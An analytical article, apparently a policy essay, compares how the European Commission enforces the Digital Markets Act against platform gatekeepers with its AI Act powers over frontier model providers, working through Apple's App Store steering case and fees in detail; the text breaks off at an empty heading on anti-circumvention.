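# What Digital Markets Act enforcement suggests for supervising frontier AI developers

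## The Digital Markets Act, the AI Act and who enforces them

The European Union's 2022 *Digital Markets Act* (DMA) sets rules of conduct for the largest online platforms. It binds a short list of companies, called "gatekeepers", whose app stores, search engines, social networks and similar services other businesses need to reach customers. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, enforces it. Under the AI Act of 2024, the Commission also supervises companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. It does this through a department called the AI Office.

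The Commission has enforced the DMA's duties since March 2024, but it has had powers over AI models only since August 2026. It faces some of the same difficulties with frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, as it does with platforms. Both groups of companies are few, large and mostly American, and they know far more about their products than any official does. How much of the experience with platforms applies to AI developers depends partly on what each law allows the Commission to do, and the two laws differ more than one might expect given that the Commission enforces both.

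### Why the DMA sets duties in advance

Before the DMA, the Commission relied on competition law, which forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. To enforce it, an authority has to define a market, show that the company dominates it and prove the abuse, all after the conduct has begun. In the best-known case, over Google's treatment of rival shopping-comparison sites, the Commission opened proceedings in 2010, imposed a fine in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024.

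That pace is a particular problem in digital markets. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), a review of the DMA's first years, lists the reasons: network effects (a service gains value as more people use it), economies of scale, advantages from data and high barriers to entry. One firm can come to dominate such a market and stay dominant. The impact assessment behind the DMA concluded that enforcement after the event could not deal with this alone.

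The DMA therefore spells out what a gatekeeper must and must not do, and these duties apply whether or not anyone has proved harm in the particular case. The burden also shifts to the gatekeeper, which has to "ensure and demonstrate" compliance through measures that work in practice. Competition law still applies alongside the DMA.

The price is some rigidity. A list of duties catches the practices that legislators had in mind, and a new practice may fit none of them. The Commission can stretch existing duties to cover more services or more users, after a market investigation, but adding a new type of service to the law takes new legislation. (The present list includes "virtual assistants" and does not name AI chatbots or models.)

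### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

The DMA lists ten types of core platform service, including search engines, app stores and other online marketplaces, social networks, operating systems, web browsers, cloud computing and online advertising. A company that provides one of them is designated a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the EU market, the service is an important gateway between businesses and users, and the company's position is entrenched or soon will be.

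Since those conditions are vague, the European Union attached a numerical presumption to each:

- Impact: EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. The company must also offer the same service in at least three member states.
- Gateway: at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
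- Entrenchment: those user numbers in each of the last three years.

A company that meets all three thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The company may argue that, exceptionally, its service is not a gateway even though it meets the thresholds. This argument is hard to win because the Commission can reject it without further inquiry unless it "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. If the argument meets that standard, the Commission may open a market investigation, which it tries to finish within five months.

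The Commission can also designate a company that does not meet the numerical thresholds. It considers factors such as data advantages, switching costs and how the company's businesses support one another, and aims to finish within a year. If a company's position is not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be, the Commission may impose only some of the duties. The DMA expressly forbids companies from splitting a service to stay under the thresholds.

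Each designation names the services it covers, and the gatekeeper has six months to make them comply with the Act. As of the European Commission's April 2026 review, seven companies were gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft), with 23 core platform services between them.

### Three of the duties

Under Article 5(4), a gatekeeper must let businesses such as app developers, free of charge, tell users about cheaper offers elsewhere and conclude contracts with them there. Article 5(2) bars a gatekeeper from combining a person's personal data from one of its services with data from another unless that person has been given a specific choice and has consented. Article 6(7) requires the maker of an operating system to give other companies' devices and services the same access to its hardware and software features as its own products have, also free of charge,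 though the maker may take strictly necessary steps to protect the system's integrity.

Legislators treated the Article 5 duties as clear enough to apply as written. They expected that the Article 6 duties, such as interoperability or sharing search data with rival search engines, might need technical detail for each company, and they gave the Commission a procedure for supplying it.

### The DMA's enforcement ladder

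From the mildest step to the harshest, enforcement runs as follows.

1. The gatekeeper files a compliance report within six months of designation, describing the measures it has taken, and publishes a summary. It updates both at least once a year. It must also have compliance officers who are independent of its operating business.
2. Commission officials discuss those measures with the company in what they call the regulatory dialogue. This is mostly informal. The European Commission's review describes officials continuously assessing the gatekeepers' consent screens in this way. Behind the talks stand formal powers to demand documents, data and algorithms and to inspect premises. Competitors and users can send in complaints, although the Commission has no obligation to act on them.
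3. The Commission may adopt a specification decision, a binding instruction on how one gatekeeper must meet a duty. It has six months from opening the procedure, must send the company its preliminary findings within three, and invites outside comment on a public summary. The decision finds no breach and carries no fine, but disobeying it is an offence in itself. This tool covers Articles 6 and 7 (the latter deals with messaging services). It reaches Article 5 only where the Commission has opened the procedure over circumvention, meaning conduct that satisfies the wording of a duty while defeating its purpose.
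4. The Commission may open non-compliance proceedings. It sends preliminary findings, receives the company's reply and tries to decide within 12 months, a target and not a hard deadline. A non-compliance decision orders the company to end the breach and explain how it will do so.
5. That decision may include a fine of up to 10% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year. The ceiling doubles to 20% if the company has committed the same or a similar breach, on the same service, within eight years of an earlier decision. Withholding information or supplying misleading answers carries a separate maximum of 1%.
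6. If the company still does not obey, the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay.

The Commission can open non-compliance proceedings without taking the earlier steps, and a specification decision does not stop it from fining the company later.

The DMA treats three non-compliance decisions within eight years as systematic non-compliance. If the company has also kept or strengthened its gatekeeper position, the Commission may go beyond the usual penalties and impose structural remedies or temporarily ban it from buying certain companies. The DMA lets the Commission turn a company's promises into binding commitments only in investigations into systematic non-compliance. In an ordinary case, a gatekeeper can offer changes and the Commission can decide not to proceed, but neither can later rely on a commitment decision.

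### What the AI Act requires of model providers

The AI Act calls a developer a "provider" once it places a model on the EU market, and the Act applies wherever the company is based, as the scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model, without prior designation, to keep technical documentation, give information to the authorities and to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* quotes the Commission's summary of these duties. Providers of most open-source models have lighter duties.

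Extra duties apply to a "model with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach. The Commission can also amend the threshold as the technology changes.

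This resembles the DMA's gatekeeper test, including the rebuttal and the second, qualitative route. But the AI Act's threshold applies to a single model, while the DMA's thresholds measure a company's size and its hold on users. A start-up with few customers is therefore in scope of the AI Act if it has done one very large training run.

Under Article 55, providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. Help Net Security, drawing on the Commission's account, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation among the systemic risks.

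A duty to reduce a risk is much less specific than a duty to let an app developer show a link. To spell out what reducing a risk requires, independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission says most relevant providers have signed. Signatories can point to the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while other providers must show this another way.

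The Code has modest legal weight. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, removed the Commission's option to formally approve such a code and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The amendments' preamble states that codes grant no presumption of conformity, so following the Code helps a provider show compliance but does not prove it. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the duties in Articles 51 to 55 or the Commission's powers over models.

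### The Commission's powers over AI models

The usual starting point is the European Commission's power under Article 91 of the AI Act to request the documentation a provider must keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is made. The Act thus writes into law something like the talks that developed in practice under the DMA.

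If a provider's answers to an information request are insufficient, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it, without showing that an information request has failed. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedural rules for these cases, lets officials ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Officials can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what they tested.

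Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to comply with the basic duties, or to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can also ask for steps to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

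Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the grounds: breaching the Act, failing to answer an information request or answering it misleadingly, ignoring a measure under Article 93, and denying access for an evaluation. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply.

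Under the procedural rules, the European Commission may also order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, based on a prima facie finding of a breach and before it has opened proceedings. This power is in the implementing regulation, not in the articles of the AI Act itself, which may give a provider an argument against it in court.

### The two laws side by side

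The main dates, including those that European Sources Online records for the DMA's adoption, are these:

- 14 September 2022: Parliament and Council sign the DMA, which enters into force on 1 November.
- September 2023: the Commission designates the first gatekeepers.
- 7 March 2024: the DMA's duties begin to bind them.
- 1 August 2024: the AI Act enters into force.
- 2 August 2025: the duties for general-purpose AI models begin to apply.
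- 27 July 2026: the Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's powers over model providers begin. It sends its first formal information requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq.
- 2 August 2027: models already on the market before August 2025 must comply.

| | DMA: gatekeepers | AI Act: general-purpose AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Companies the Commission has designated, for named services | Every provider on the EU market; extra duties for models with systemic risk |
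| Information | Documents, data, algorithms (Art. 21) | Documentation and other necessary information (Art. 91) |
| Inspection of premises | Yes (Art. 23) | No |
| Technical testing | Access to algorithms and test information; outside experts may assist | Evaluation of the model, with access up to employee level (Art. 92) |
| Instructions without a finding of breach | Specification decision, within six months (Art. 8) | Request for measures, no fixed period (Art. 93) |
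| Binding commitments | Only in cases of systematic non-compliance | During structured dialogue, for systemic risks |
| Interim measures | Only within non-compliance proceedings | Before proceedings open |
| Strongest remedy | Structural remedies, temporary ban on acquisitions | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| Maximum fine | 10% of worldwide turnover, 20% for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
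| Maximum fine for withholding information | 1% of worldwide turnover | Same as for any other breach |
| Periodic penalty payments | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | None |

A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €2 billion under the DMA, or €4 billion for a repeated breach, and up to €600 million under the AI Act. The €15 million figure only matters for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For refusing to hand over information, however, the AI Act has the higher maximum, which for this company would be €600 million, compared with €200 million under the DMA.

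The gap in the last row may matter more than the difference in fines. Under the DMA, periodic penalties on the same company could reach about €2.7 million a day and continue until it complies. The 2026 amendments let the AI Office impose daily penalties and carry out on-site inspections, but only for AI systems, including those that a provider builds on its own model. These systems include chatbots but not the models underneath them. If a developer pays its fine and still declines to reduce a risk in the model itself, the Commission cannot impose daily penalties. It would have to start a new case or move to restrict the model.

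## The Commission's DMA team and the outsiders it relies on

Two Commission departments enforce the DMA jointly. The Directorate-General for Competition (DG Competition) has long experience of investigating companies and defending its decisions in court. The Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT) has more experience of regulation. Their joint team is small for its workload and has limited inside knowledge, so it relies on outsiders, including rivals, app developers, consumer groups, company insiders and national competition authorities.

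### Staff and workload

In 2022 the Commission planned to put 80 people on DMA enforcement, 55 of them through internal appointments from the two departments, according to Table.Media's *DMA* (2022). Andreas Schwab, the member of the European Parliament (MEP) who led its work on the law, wanted at least 150. Before the law's duties began to apply, nine economists and lawyers called the Commission's resources "limited and probably insufficient" in their recommendations, *Enforcing the Digital Markets Act* (Crémer, Dinielli and colleagues, 2023).

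A current official headcount is hard to find, as is a breakdown of staff between the two departments. The European Commission's April 2026 review describes the team by profession, listing economists, data scientists, engineers, and lawyers specialised in competition and privacy. DG Competition's organisation chart (European Commission, 2026) also shows a chief technology officer and a unit for economic analysis, but the department handles mergers and state aid as well.

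The workload is easier to establish. By the time of the April 2026 review, the Commission had:

- opened six non-compliance proceedings, of which two had ended in fines (for Apple and Meta), one had closed after Apple changed its product, and three were still running (one on Apple, two on Alphabet);
- opened four specification proceedings and finished two;
- begun three market investigations into cloud computing;
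- handled 15 attempts by companies to rebut the presumption that they are gatekeepers, five of which led to further market investigations;
- held hundreds of meetings with businesses that hoped to benefit from the DMA.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes 2025 report on the Digital Markets Act implementation* (2026) mentions an investigation into whether media publishers' content is demoted in search results, which the list of six proceedings does not mention separately. Staff also have to defend the Commission's decisions in court and, during 2026, review whether the first five American gatekeepers still qualify.

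If the team still numbers about 80, it has about 11 people for each of the seven gatekeepers, or three to four for each of their 23 services. The gatekeepers can hire as many lawyers as they like. Schwab told fellow MEPs in January 2025 that the Commission needed more staff to counterbalance the companies (Stieffatre, *European Parliament’s monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources*).

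Crémer and colleagues cite an estimate that the equivalent of 1,195 full-time staff work on EU telecoms rules. About 1,100 of them work for national regulators and only 60 for the Commission, fewer than it planned for the DMA. The DMA lacks this national layer because the Commission is its sole public enforcer.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a sister law on illegal content and other risks on online platforms, is a closer match. Its staff was due to grow from 100 in 2024 to 200 by the end of 2025, according to a hostile parliamentary question by Steger and Khan (2025), *DSA recruitment drive setting the stage for a powerful Brussels censorship machine*. Unlike the DMA, the DSA requires large platforms to pay a fee towards their supervision. *Urgent Call for Strict Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act* (2024), a joint letter to the Commission, called for gatekeepers to contribute too, as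 did some respondents to the 2026 review. The Commission reportedly has no such plan (PYMNTS, *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*).

Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) cites a study of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries in which larger agencies tended to do better work. This is only a correlation, and a well-regarded agency may find it easier to get a bigger budget. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), a resolution of 30 April, calls for "a significant reinforcement of staffing". In the debate on the resolution, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei complained of slow decisions and too few staff, though he thought the Commission was moving in the right direction, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs implore European Commission to toughen up implementation of Digital Markets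 Act*. In its own review, the Commission answered such concerns by pointing to the team's range of expertise, but did not commit to a larger team.

### What the company knows and the regulator does not

More staff would not remove the information problem. Some breaches are easy to spot. If a gatekeeper withholds advertising data that it must give publishers, the publishers can report it. Self-preferencing, where a search engine or marketplace ranks its owner's services above those of rivals, is much harder to prove because the evidence is inside the ranking algorithm.

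Crémer and colleagues compare two things a gatekeeper might write in its compliance report. If it describes A/B tests, in which different groups of users see different versions of a product, and gives the results, officials have to check the quality of the tests, which is difficult. If it instead states that the data used to build its algorithm do not include the seller's identity, officials have the harder task of working out for themselves whether the algorithm favours the company.

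The law puts the burden of proof on gatekeepers because they know their business and, as Bacchiega and Tombal (2024) write in *Agency Insights*, "the true technical possibilities and limitations of their services". Bacchiega was then the director for digital platforms in DG Competition, and Tombal was a case handler there. Even with the burden of proof on it, a company may call a change impossible when it is merely expensive, and Bacchiega and Tombal accept that officials need to be critical of what gatekeepers tell them. Technical talks with the companies help, but officials have to ask somebody else for an independent view of the product.

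### Where the outside information comes from

Rivals and business users are the most important source. They work in the same markets and employ software engineers and data scientists who can find flaws in a gatekeeper's proposal. Bacchiega and Tombal write that months of contact with them helped officials bring more concrete proposals to the gatekeepers. Outsiders can write to the team or ask for a meeting, and the Commission also sends them requests for information. It encourages gatekeepers to consult them while a solution is still being designed, and it considers market testing when it assesses a company's efforts.

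Outsiders need to know what a gatekeeper has done before they can comment on it. The public summaries of compliance reports are supposed to tell them, and annual workshops let them question the company directly. The Commission added the workshops, which the DMA does not require. In June and July 2025 it held six, one each for Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, lasting between half a day and a day. About 1,800 participants registered in total. Recordings are public, and after talks with civil society groups the Commission made participants' links to gatekeepers more transparent, according to its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

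Those links complicate the use of outside evidence. About 27% of respondents to the main consultation for the 2026 review declared an affiliation with at least one gatekeeper. Many had ordinary commercial ties, such as selling an app through a gatekeeper's store, and a company in that position may have good reason to complain. Other respondents received funding from a gatekeeper or advised one. Rivals also have their own interests, and may ask for more than the law gives them.

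The whistleblower tool lets people with inside knowledge report anonymously and in any official EU language. It received 152 submissions between May 2024 and spring 2026, roughly six a month, which is modest given how many people the companies employ. The Commission says that the number and quality of submissions have risen and that "in several instances" they triggered or added to an investigation. Even a single engineer who knows how a ranking system works could be more useful to the Commission than many compliance reports.

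National competition authorities supply people and information. Several have lent experts to joint teams in the Commission, and authorities have also sent companies information requests about possible DMA breaches. Germany's government set up a channel for complaints from businesses and consumers, which Crémer and colleagues thought could help set priorities. Private companies can also go to national courts without waiting for the Commission, which knew of close to ten such cases by April 2026. In one, the email provider 1&1 Mail & Media won an injunction from a court in Mainz in August 2025 that ordered Alphabet to stop requiring a Gmail account when users set up Android phones.

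### Complaints about the process

Respondents to the 2026 review broadly supported this way of working, but they had plenty of criticism of how it works in practice. Several called the compliance reports self-serving narratives that nobody independent had verified. Others objected to the amount of text that gatekeepers black out in the public versions. They suggested compulsory independent audits, tests with published results and a clear set of performance indicators. The Commission intends to revise its reporting template, with more specific indicators, and to look for ways to improve the public versions. It has not taken up compulsory audits of the compliance measures themselves. (The audits that the DMA already requires cover the techniques gatekeepers use to profile consumers.)

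Workshop participants complained that gatekeepers gave evasive or incomplete answers, especially about the practical effects of their changes. The Commission promises to use participants' feedback to improve the events each year. That may help with the format, but company representatives face no penalty for dodging questions at a workshop. The Commission can follow up with a formal information request, and it can fine a company that gives a misleading answer.

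Retaliation is a harder problem, because a small developer may depend for most of its income on the app store it wants to complain about. Slightly more than 15% of responses to the main consultation were anonymous, and many businesses left it to their trade associations to reply. Fear is one explanation, though saving time is another. The European Parliament wants secure complaint channels and safeguards against retaliation. The Commission already has the whistleblower tool, and in formal cases it lets only a gatekeeper's outside advisers see the full file, in a controlled data room. But some respondents criticised the Commission for not revealing which third parties inform its talks with gatekeepers.

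Some respondents also wanted a formal complaint procedure like the one in competition law, as well as binding deadlines for non-compliance cases. The Commission says it has an open-door policy and will publish more guidance on how to take part. It sees no reason for now to change the deadlines.

### The 2023 advice and what became of it

Crémer and colleagues foresaw several of these difficulties. They described the decision to open a case as a simple calculation: the probability of finding a breach times the benefit of finding it, including deterrence, minus the public cost of the procedure.

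Under this calculation, companies can benefit from writing vague compliance reports. A vague report suggests that the company has something to hide, which raises the probability of a breach. But it also makes the case more expensive to investigate, and the second effect may be stronger. If so, an agency that considered only short-run costs would investigate the companies with the most informative reports, and every company would learn to be vague. The group therefore advised the Commission to treat a poor report as a warning sign, to spend substantial resources investigating the company that wrote it, and to announce this policy in advance.

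There is little public sign that this happened. All six proceedings listed in the 2026 review concern duties under Articles 5 and 6, not the duty to report. A bad report may still have moved a company up the Commission's list of priorities, but if so, the threat was not visible enough to stop respondents from calling the reports self-serving two years into enforcement.

The group's main advice on staffing was to have some officials specialise in a single gatekeeper and others in a type of service, such as search. The gatekeeper specialists should have a key role in investigations, perhaps the leading one. They would know the business model and the people responsible for each product, and would be more likely to notice if a company renamed or reorganised a service to escape a duty. Crémer and colleagues acknowledged that officials who deal with one company for years may come to see things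 its way, and suggested rotating staff. It is difficult to judge from outside how far the Commission has followed this advice. The workshops are organised by gatekeeper, while Bacchiega and Tombal describe a map of which obligations matter for each service.

Other recommendations are easier to check.

| Advice in 2023 | Position by spring 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Publish procedural rules early | The Commission adopted them in April 2023. Gatekeepers still want oral hearings. |
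| After the first year, require figures showing the effects of compliance measures | The Commission plans more specific indicators in a revised template. |
| Make public summaries useful to businesses and consumers | Respondents still complain of redactions and missing detail. |
| Form joint teams with national authorities | Several authorities have lent experts. Some want earlier news of talks with gatekeepers. |
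| Begin to create an independent evaluation of the DMA | The Commission reviewed the law itself and may develop a framework for assessing its impact. |

The Commission has done best on the items it controls, such as procedure and cooperation with national authorities. It has made less progress in getting gatekeepers to disclose information that others can check. There is also no independent evaluation, so the most detailed account of how well the Commission enforces the DMA is its own. Bruegel considered the more radical step of moving enforcement to an independent agency, but concluded that this may be unsuitable for the DMA at present.

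### Who has a reason to complain

The DMA team can cover 23 services partly because other companies monitor them at their own expense. A smartwatch maker loses sales if its product works badly with an iPhone, so it has a commercial reason to complain, and its engineers can identify the missing function. The team depends on outsiders with both that motive and that technical knowledge, and there may be no equivalent group watching frontier AI developers.

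Even under the DMA, outside attention is uneven. Access to gatekeepers' devices and software came up repeatedly in the consultation. The duty to obtain consent before combining personal data got little attention, although at some gatekeepers more than 45% of users refuse when asked. The Commission still brought a case against Meta under this duty, but in that case every user could see the disputed choice on screen.

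Article 6(2), which bars a gatekeeper from using business users' non-public data to compete with them, is harder for outsiders to help enforce. A seller on a marketplace has a strong financial interest in the rule but cannot see what the platform does with the seller's data. Crémer and colleagues expected breaches to be relatively difficult to investigate, and none of the six proceedings concerns Article 6(2). Gatekeepers may be complying, or business users may be unable to detect breaches.

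## Apple's App Store payment rules and the problem of circumvention

The breach was easy to detect in the Commission's first DMA case against Apple. App developers had the disputed terms in their contracts, and Apple did not contest that one set of terms banned what the law required it to allow. Even so, almost 31 months passed between March 2024, when the duty took effect, and October 2026, when Apple introduced terms that the Commission welcomed. Many developers believe the new terms also break the law.

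### Apple's terms before and after March 2024

When someone buys a subscription inside an iPhone app, Apple's In-App Purchase system normally handles the payment and Apple takes a commission. A developer who sells the same subscription on a website can avoid the commission and charge less. Telling app users about such an offer is called steering, and Article 5(4) requires Apple to allow it free of charge.

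Apple's original terms banned all steering inside apps. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100109* (2025), which later fined Apple, describes a commission of 30%, or 15% for some sales, and a ban on buttons, links and messages about cheaper offers elsewhere. Developers could still email their customers.

On 7 March 2024, the day the duty began to bind, Apple let developers choose between keeping those terms and signing new ones that allowed a link. The link came with conditions:

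- Each app could have one link per EU storefront, and it had to lead to the developer's own website.
- It had to open in the phone's default browser and not in a window inside the app.
- It could not carry data such as the customer's email address, so customers had to type in their details again.
- A warning screen appeared every time, stating in large bold type that Apple was not responsible for the privacy or security of purchases on the web.
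- The developer had to give up In-App Purchase in that app.

Apple also charged 17% on anything the customer bought within seven days of following the link, or 10% for small developers and for subscriptions after their first year. Music streaming services had separate terms, with a standard commission of 27%.

The new terms also introduced the Core Technology Fee. Once an app passed one million installs a year in the EU, Apple charged €0.50 for each further user's first install of the year. This could be expensive for an app that many people download but few pay for. If one in 20 of those further users bought a single €10 subscription, the fees for all 20 would equal its full price. The original terms had no such fee, so a popular app could take on a large new cost just to be allowed to show a link.

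### The investigation and the fine

The Commission opened its case on 25 March 2024, less than three weeks after the new terms appeared. It sent Apple five requests for information, sent another to eleven smartphone makers, and issued preliminary findings on 24 June. On the same day it opened a second case, *Case DMA.100206* (2024), on Apple's new business terms, including the Core Technology Fee.

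In August 2024, Apple announced looser rules on links and two new fees, and asked for feedback. It had not put these changes into force when the Commission adopted its decision on 23 April 2025. That was 13 months after the Commission opened the case, which is close to the 12-month target and fast by the standards of competition law.

The Commission found that the link restrictions, the recurring warning and the 17% commission all breached Article 5(4). It stated clearly that developers must pay nothing for steering or for the sales that follow, but accepted that Apple could charge for initially introducing a customer to a developer. That fee must relate to the introduction in time and scope, match its value, and include nothing for Apple's power as a gatekeeper. A commission that recurs for as long as the customer uses the app does not meet these conditions.

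The €500 million fine was 0.14% of Apple's worldwide turnover of about €361 billion in its 2024 financial year, or roughly 12 hours of sales. The legal maximum was about €36 billion. The Commission called the breach serious but counted the law's newness in Apple's favour.

The public version of the decision does not estimate what Apple earned from the unlawful terms, and the Commission held that it had no duty to measure the effects of a breach. At a 30% commission, Apple would recover the €500 million fine from about €1.7 billion of purchases. The App Store had more than 130 million users in the EU, so this is about €1 per user per month over 13 months. If the restrictions kept that much spending in Apple's payment system that would otherwise have moved to free links, Apple recovered the fine, but it is unknown whether they did.

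The threat of further penalties was much larger than the fine. The Commission gave Apple 60 days to comply, after which periodic penalty payments could reach about €49 million a day on the 2024 figures. (The Star's *EU 'welcomes' Apple steps to comply with digital rules* (2026) puts the possible maximum above €50 million.)

### From the 2025 revisions to the 2026 terms

On 26 June 2025, Apple announced new terms that let developers promote outside offers more freely and link to other apps and marketplaces. Apple replaced the 17% commission with a 2% initial acquisition fee and a store services fee of 5% or 13%, depending on the service tier the developer chose, as Gülen reported in *Apple tweaks EU App Store rules, adds news fees* (2025). Some developers also owed a new Core Technology Commission, according to MacTech's *Apple announces lots of changes* (2025).

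The Commission spent over a year assessing these changes, and there is no sign that it imposed daily penalties. Penalties at the maximum rate from late June 2025 to October 2026 would have exceeded €20 billion. Apple had promised to move every EU developer to a single business model by the start of 2026, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Updates EU App Store to Comply with Digital Markets Act* (2025), but that date passed too. In October 2025 the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 filed a *Complaint against Apple Digital Markets Act* (2025) urging the Commission to decide the second case and fine Apple again.

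On 18 August 2026, Apple (2026) announced the single set of terms, effective from 1 October. The terms replaced the Core Technology Fee with a 5% Core Technology Commission on digital sales in apps distributed outside the App Store. The old fee had been in place for two and a half years, and the European Commission had not issued a final decision on it.

The table shows what happens to the first €10 payment for a monthly subscription. It assumes a large developer with no discount and a customer who is new to the app. It leaves out VAT, the Core Technology Fee and the developer's card-processing costs.

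| Terms and method of sale | Apple's rate | Apple receives | Developer keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original: In-App Purchase | 30% | €3.00 | €7.00 |
| March 2024: link to website | 17% | €1.70 | €8.30 |
| June 2025: link, higher service tier | 2% + 13% | €1.50 | €8.50 |
| June 2025: link, lower service tier | 2% + 5% | €0.70 | €9.30 |
| October 2026: In-App Purchase | 26% | €2.60 | €7.40 |
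| October 2026: another payment provider inside the app | 20% | €2.00 | €8.00 |
| October 2026: link to website | 15% | €1.50 | €8.50 |
| October 2026: app from outside the App Store | 5% | €0.50 | €9.50 |

Apple took a larger share than the table shows from developers who owed the Core Technology Commission in 2025. At the 2026 rate of 5%, the commission would have added another €0.50.

Apple's charge on a sale through a link has therefore fallen by only €0.20 since March 2024, and a developer on the lower 2025 tier now pays more. A developer who moved from In-App Purchase on the original terms to a link gained €1.30 per payment in 2024 and gains €1.10 now, because Apple has also cut its In-App Purchase rate. Card-processing costs reduce that gain, as do sales lost when customers give up on the way to the website.

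The other restrictions have loosened much more. Under Apple's *Payment options on the App Store in the EU*, developers can send customers to any website, marketplace or app, offer In-App Purchase alongside other methods, and promote outside offers in any form. Customers can switch off the warning screen after seeing it once. Apple charges nothing if a developer mentions an offer without a tappable link. Developers must still display In-App Purchase at least as prominently as the alternatives, report their outside sales to Apple each month, and accept audits.

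A Commission spokesperson welcomed the changes. The Commission has not formally closed the case and will monitor how Apple applies the new terms, according to iGeeksBlog's *EU welcomes Apple’s new App Store terms, Epic calls them junk fees*.

Developers objected to Apple's new terms. In September 2026 the Coalition for App Fairness, whose members include Epic Games and Match Group, and 17 other organisations sent the Commission a letter pointing out that 15% "is not zero" (Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple’s new EU App Store terms still breach the DMA* (2026)). They also complained that the Commission had apparently endorsed the terms without consulting the businesses affected, as PocketGamer.biz's *Apple’s new EU App Store terms face backlash* reports. Epic warned that the law would become meaningless if the Commission stopped enforcing it, according to Free Press Journal's *Apple Changes App Store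 Fees In EU After Long Legal Battle*.

These critics have a commercial interest in lower fees, but the Commission's decision supports them. Apple has abolished its initial acquisition fee, the one kind of charge the Commission had said it could make, and has kept a commission on sales made after a user follows a link. Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* also lists a 10% rate for subscriptions after their first year, so the charge still recurs. The Commission may have accepted the 15% in return for the rest of the package, including the end of the Core Technology Fee. Its public statement did not explain how a 15% charge is consistent with "free of charge".

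### Apple's arguments

Apple defended its restrictions mainly on security grounds. It reviews apps before they enter the App Store but cannot vet the open web in the same way, so it argued that limiting links to the developer's own site reduced fraud. It also argued that keeping personal data out of link addresses protected privacy and that the warning helped customers make an informed choice. Apple still maintains that outside payments create more opportunities to steal financial information and make refunds harder to arrange.

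Apple offered little evidence that these restrictions reduced fraud, though the risk of fraud is real. It had not tested the wording of the warning, and tens of thousands of apps that sell physical goods already took outside payments without showing a warning. Apple also did not explain why music apps could have five links and other apps only one. The Commission also noted that Article 5(4) contains no security exception, unlike several other DMA duties, including the interoperability duty in Article 6(7).

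Apple argued that its fees reflected the value its technology and services bring to developers throughout their relationship with a customer, and that sharing revenue gives both sides a reason to improve the product. It read "free of charge" as covering only the promotion of an offer, not the sale that follows. The English sentence can be read either way, and the Commission conceded that the French and German versions may be ambiguous. But the Spanish, Dutch and several other versions clearly apply the phrase to both the promotion and the sale.

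The Commission also noted that Apple can earn money in other ways, since the rule covers only sales that follow steering. Apple provides something valuable, and a legislature could reasonably have let it charge for that on every sale. The EU's legislators chose not to, so Apple's objection is better aimed at the law than at how the Commission applied it.

Apple also complained that the Commission had turned a simple provision into a complicated scheme of price control, given vague explanations and failed to say in advance what fee would be acceptable. The Commission replied that it had discussed Apple's plans with the company several times, starting in October 2023, and that the law makes the gatekeeper responsible for finding a compliant solution. It had suggested a benchmark (what developers pay phone makers to pre-install their apps) but declined to name a figure.

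I find this complaint stronger since August 2026, because the Commission has welcomed Apple's terms, which include a 15% charge on existing customers' purchases. A company that had followed the 2025 decision literally would have charged nothing on those purchases.

 Apple has challenged the decision in court.

### The anti-circumvention rule

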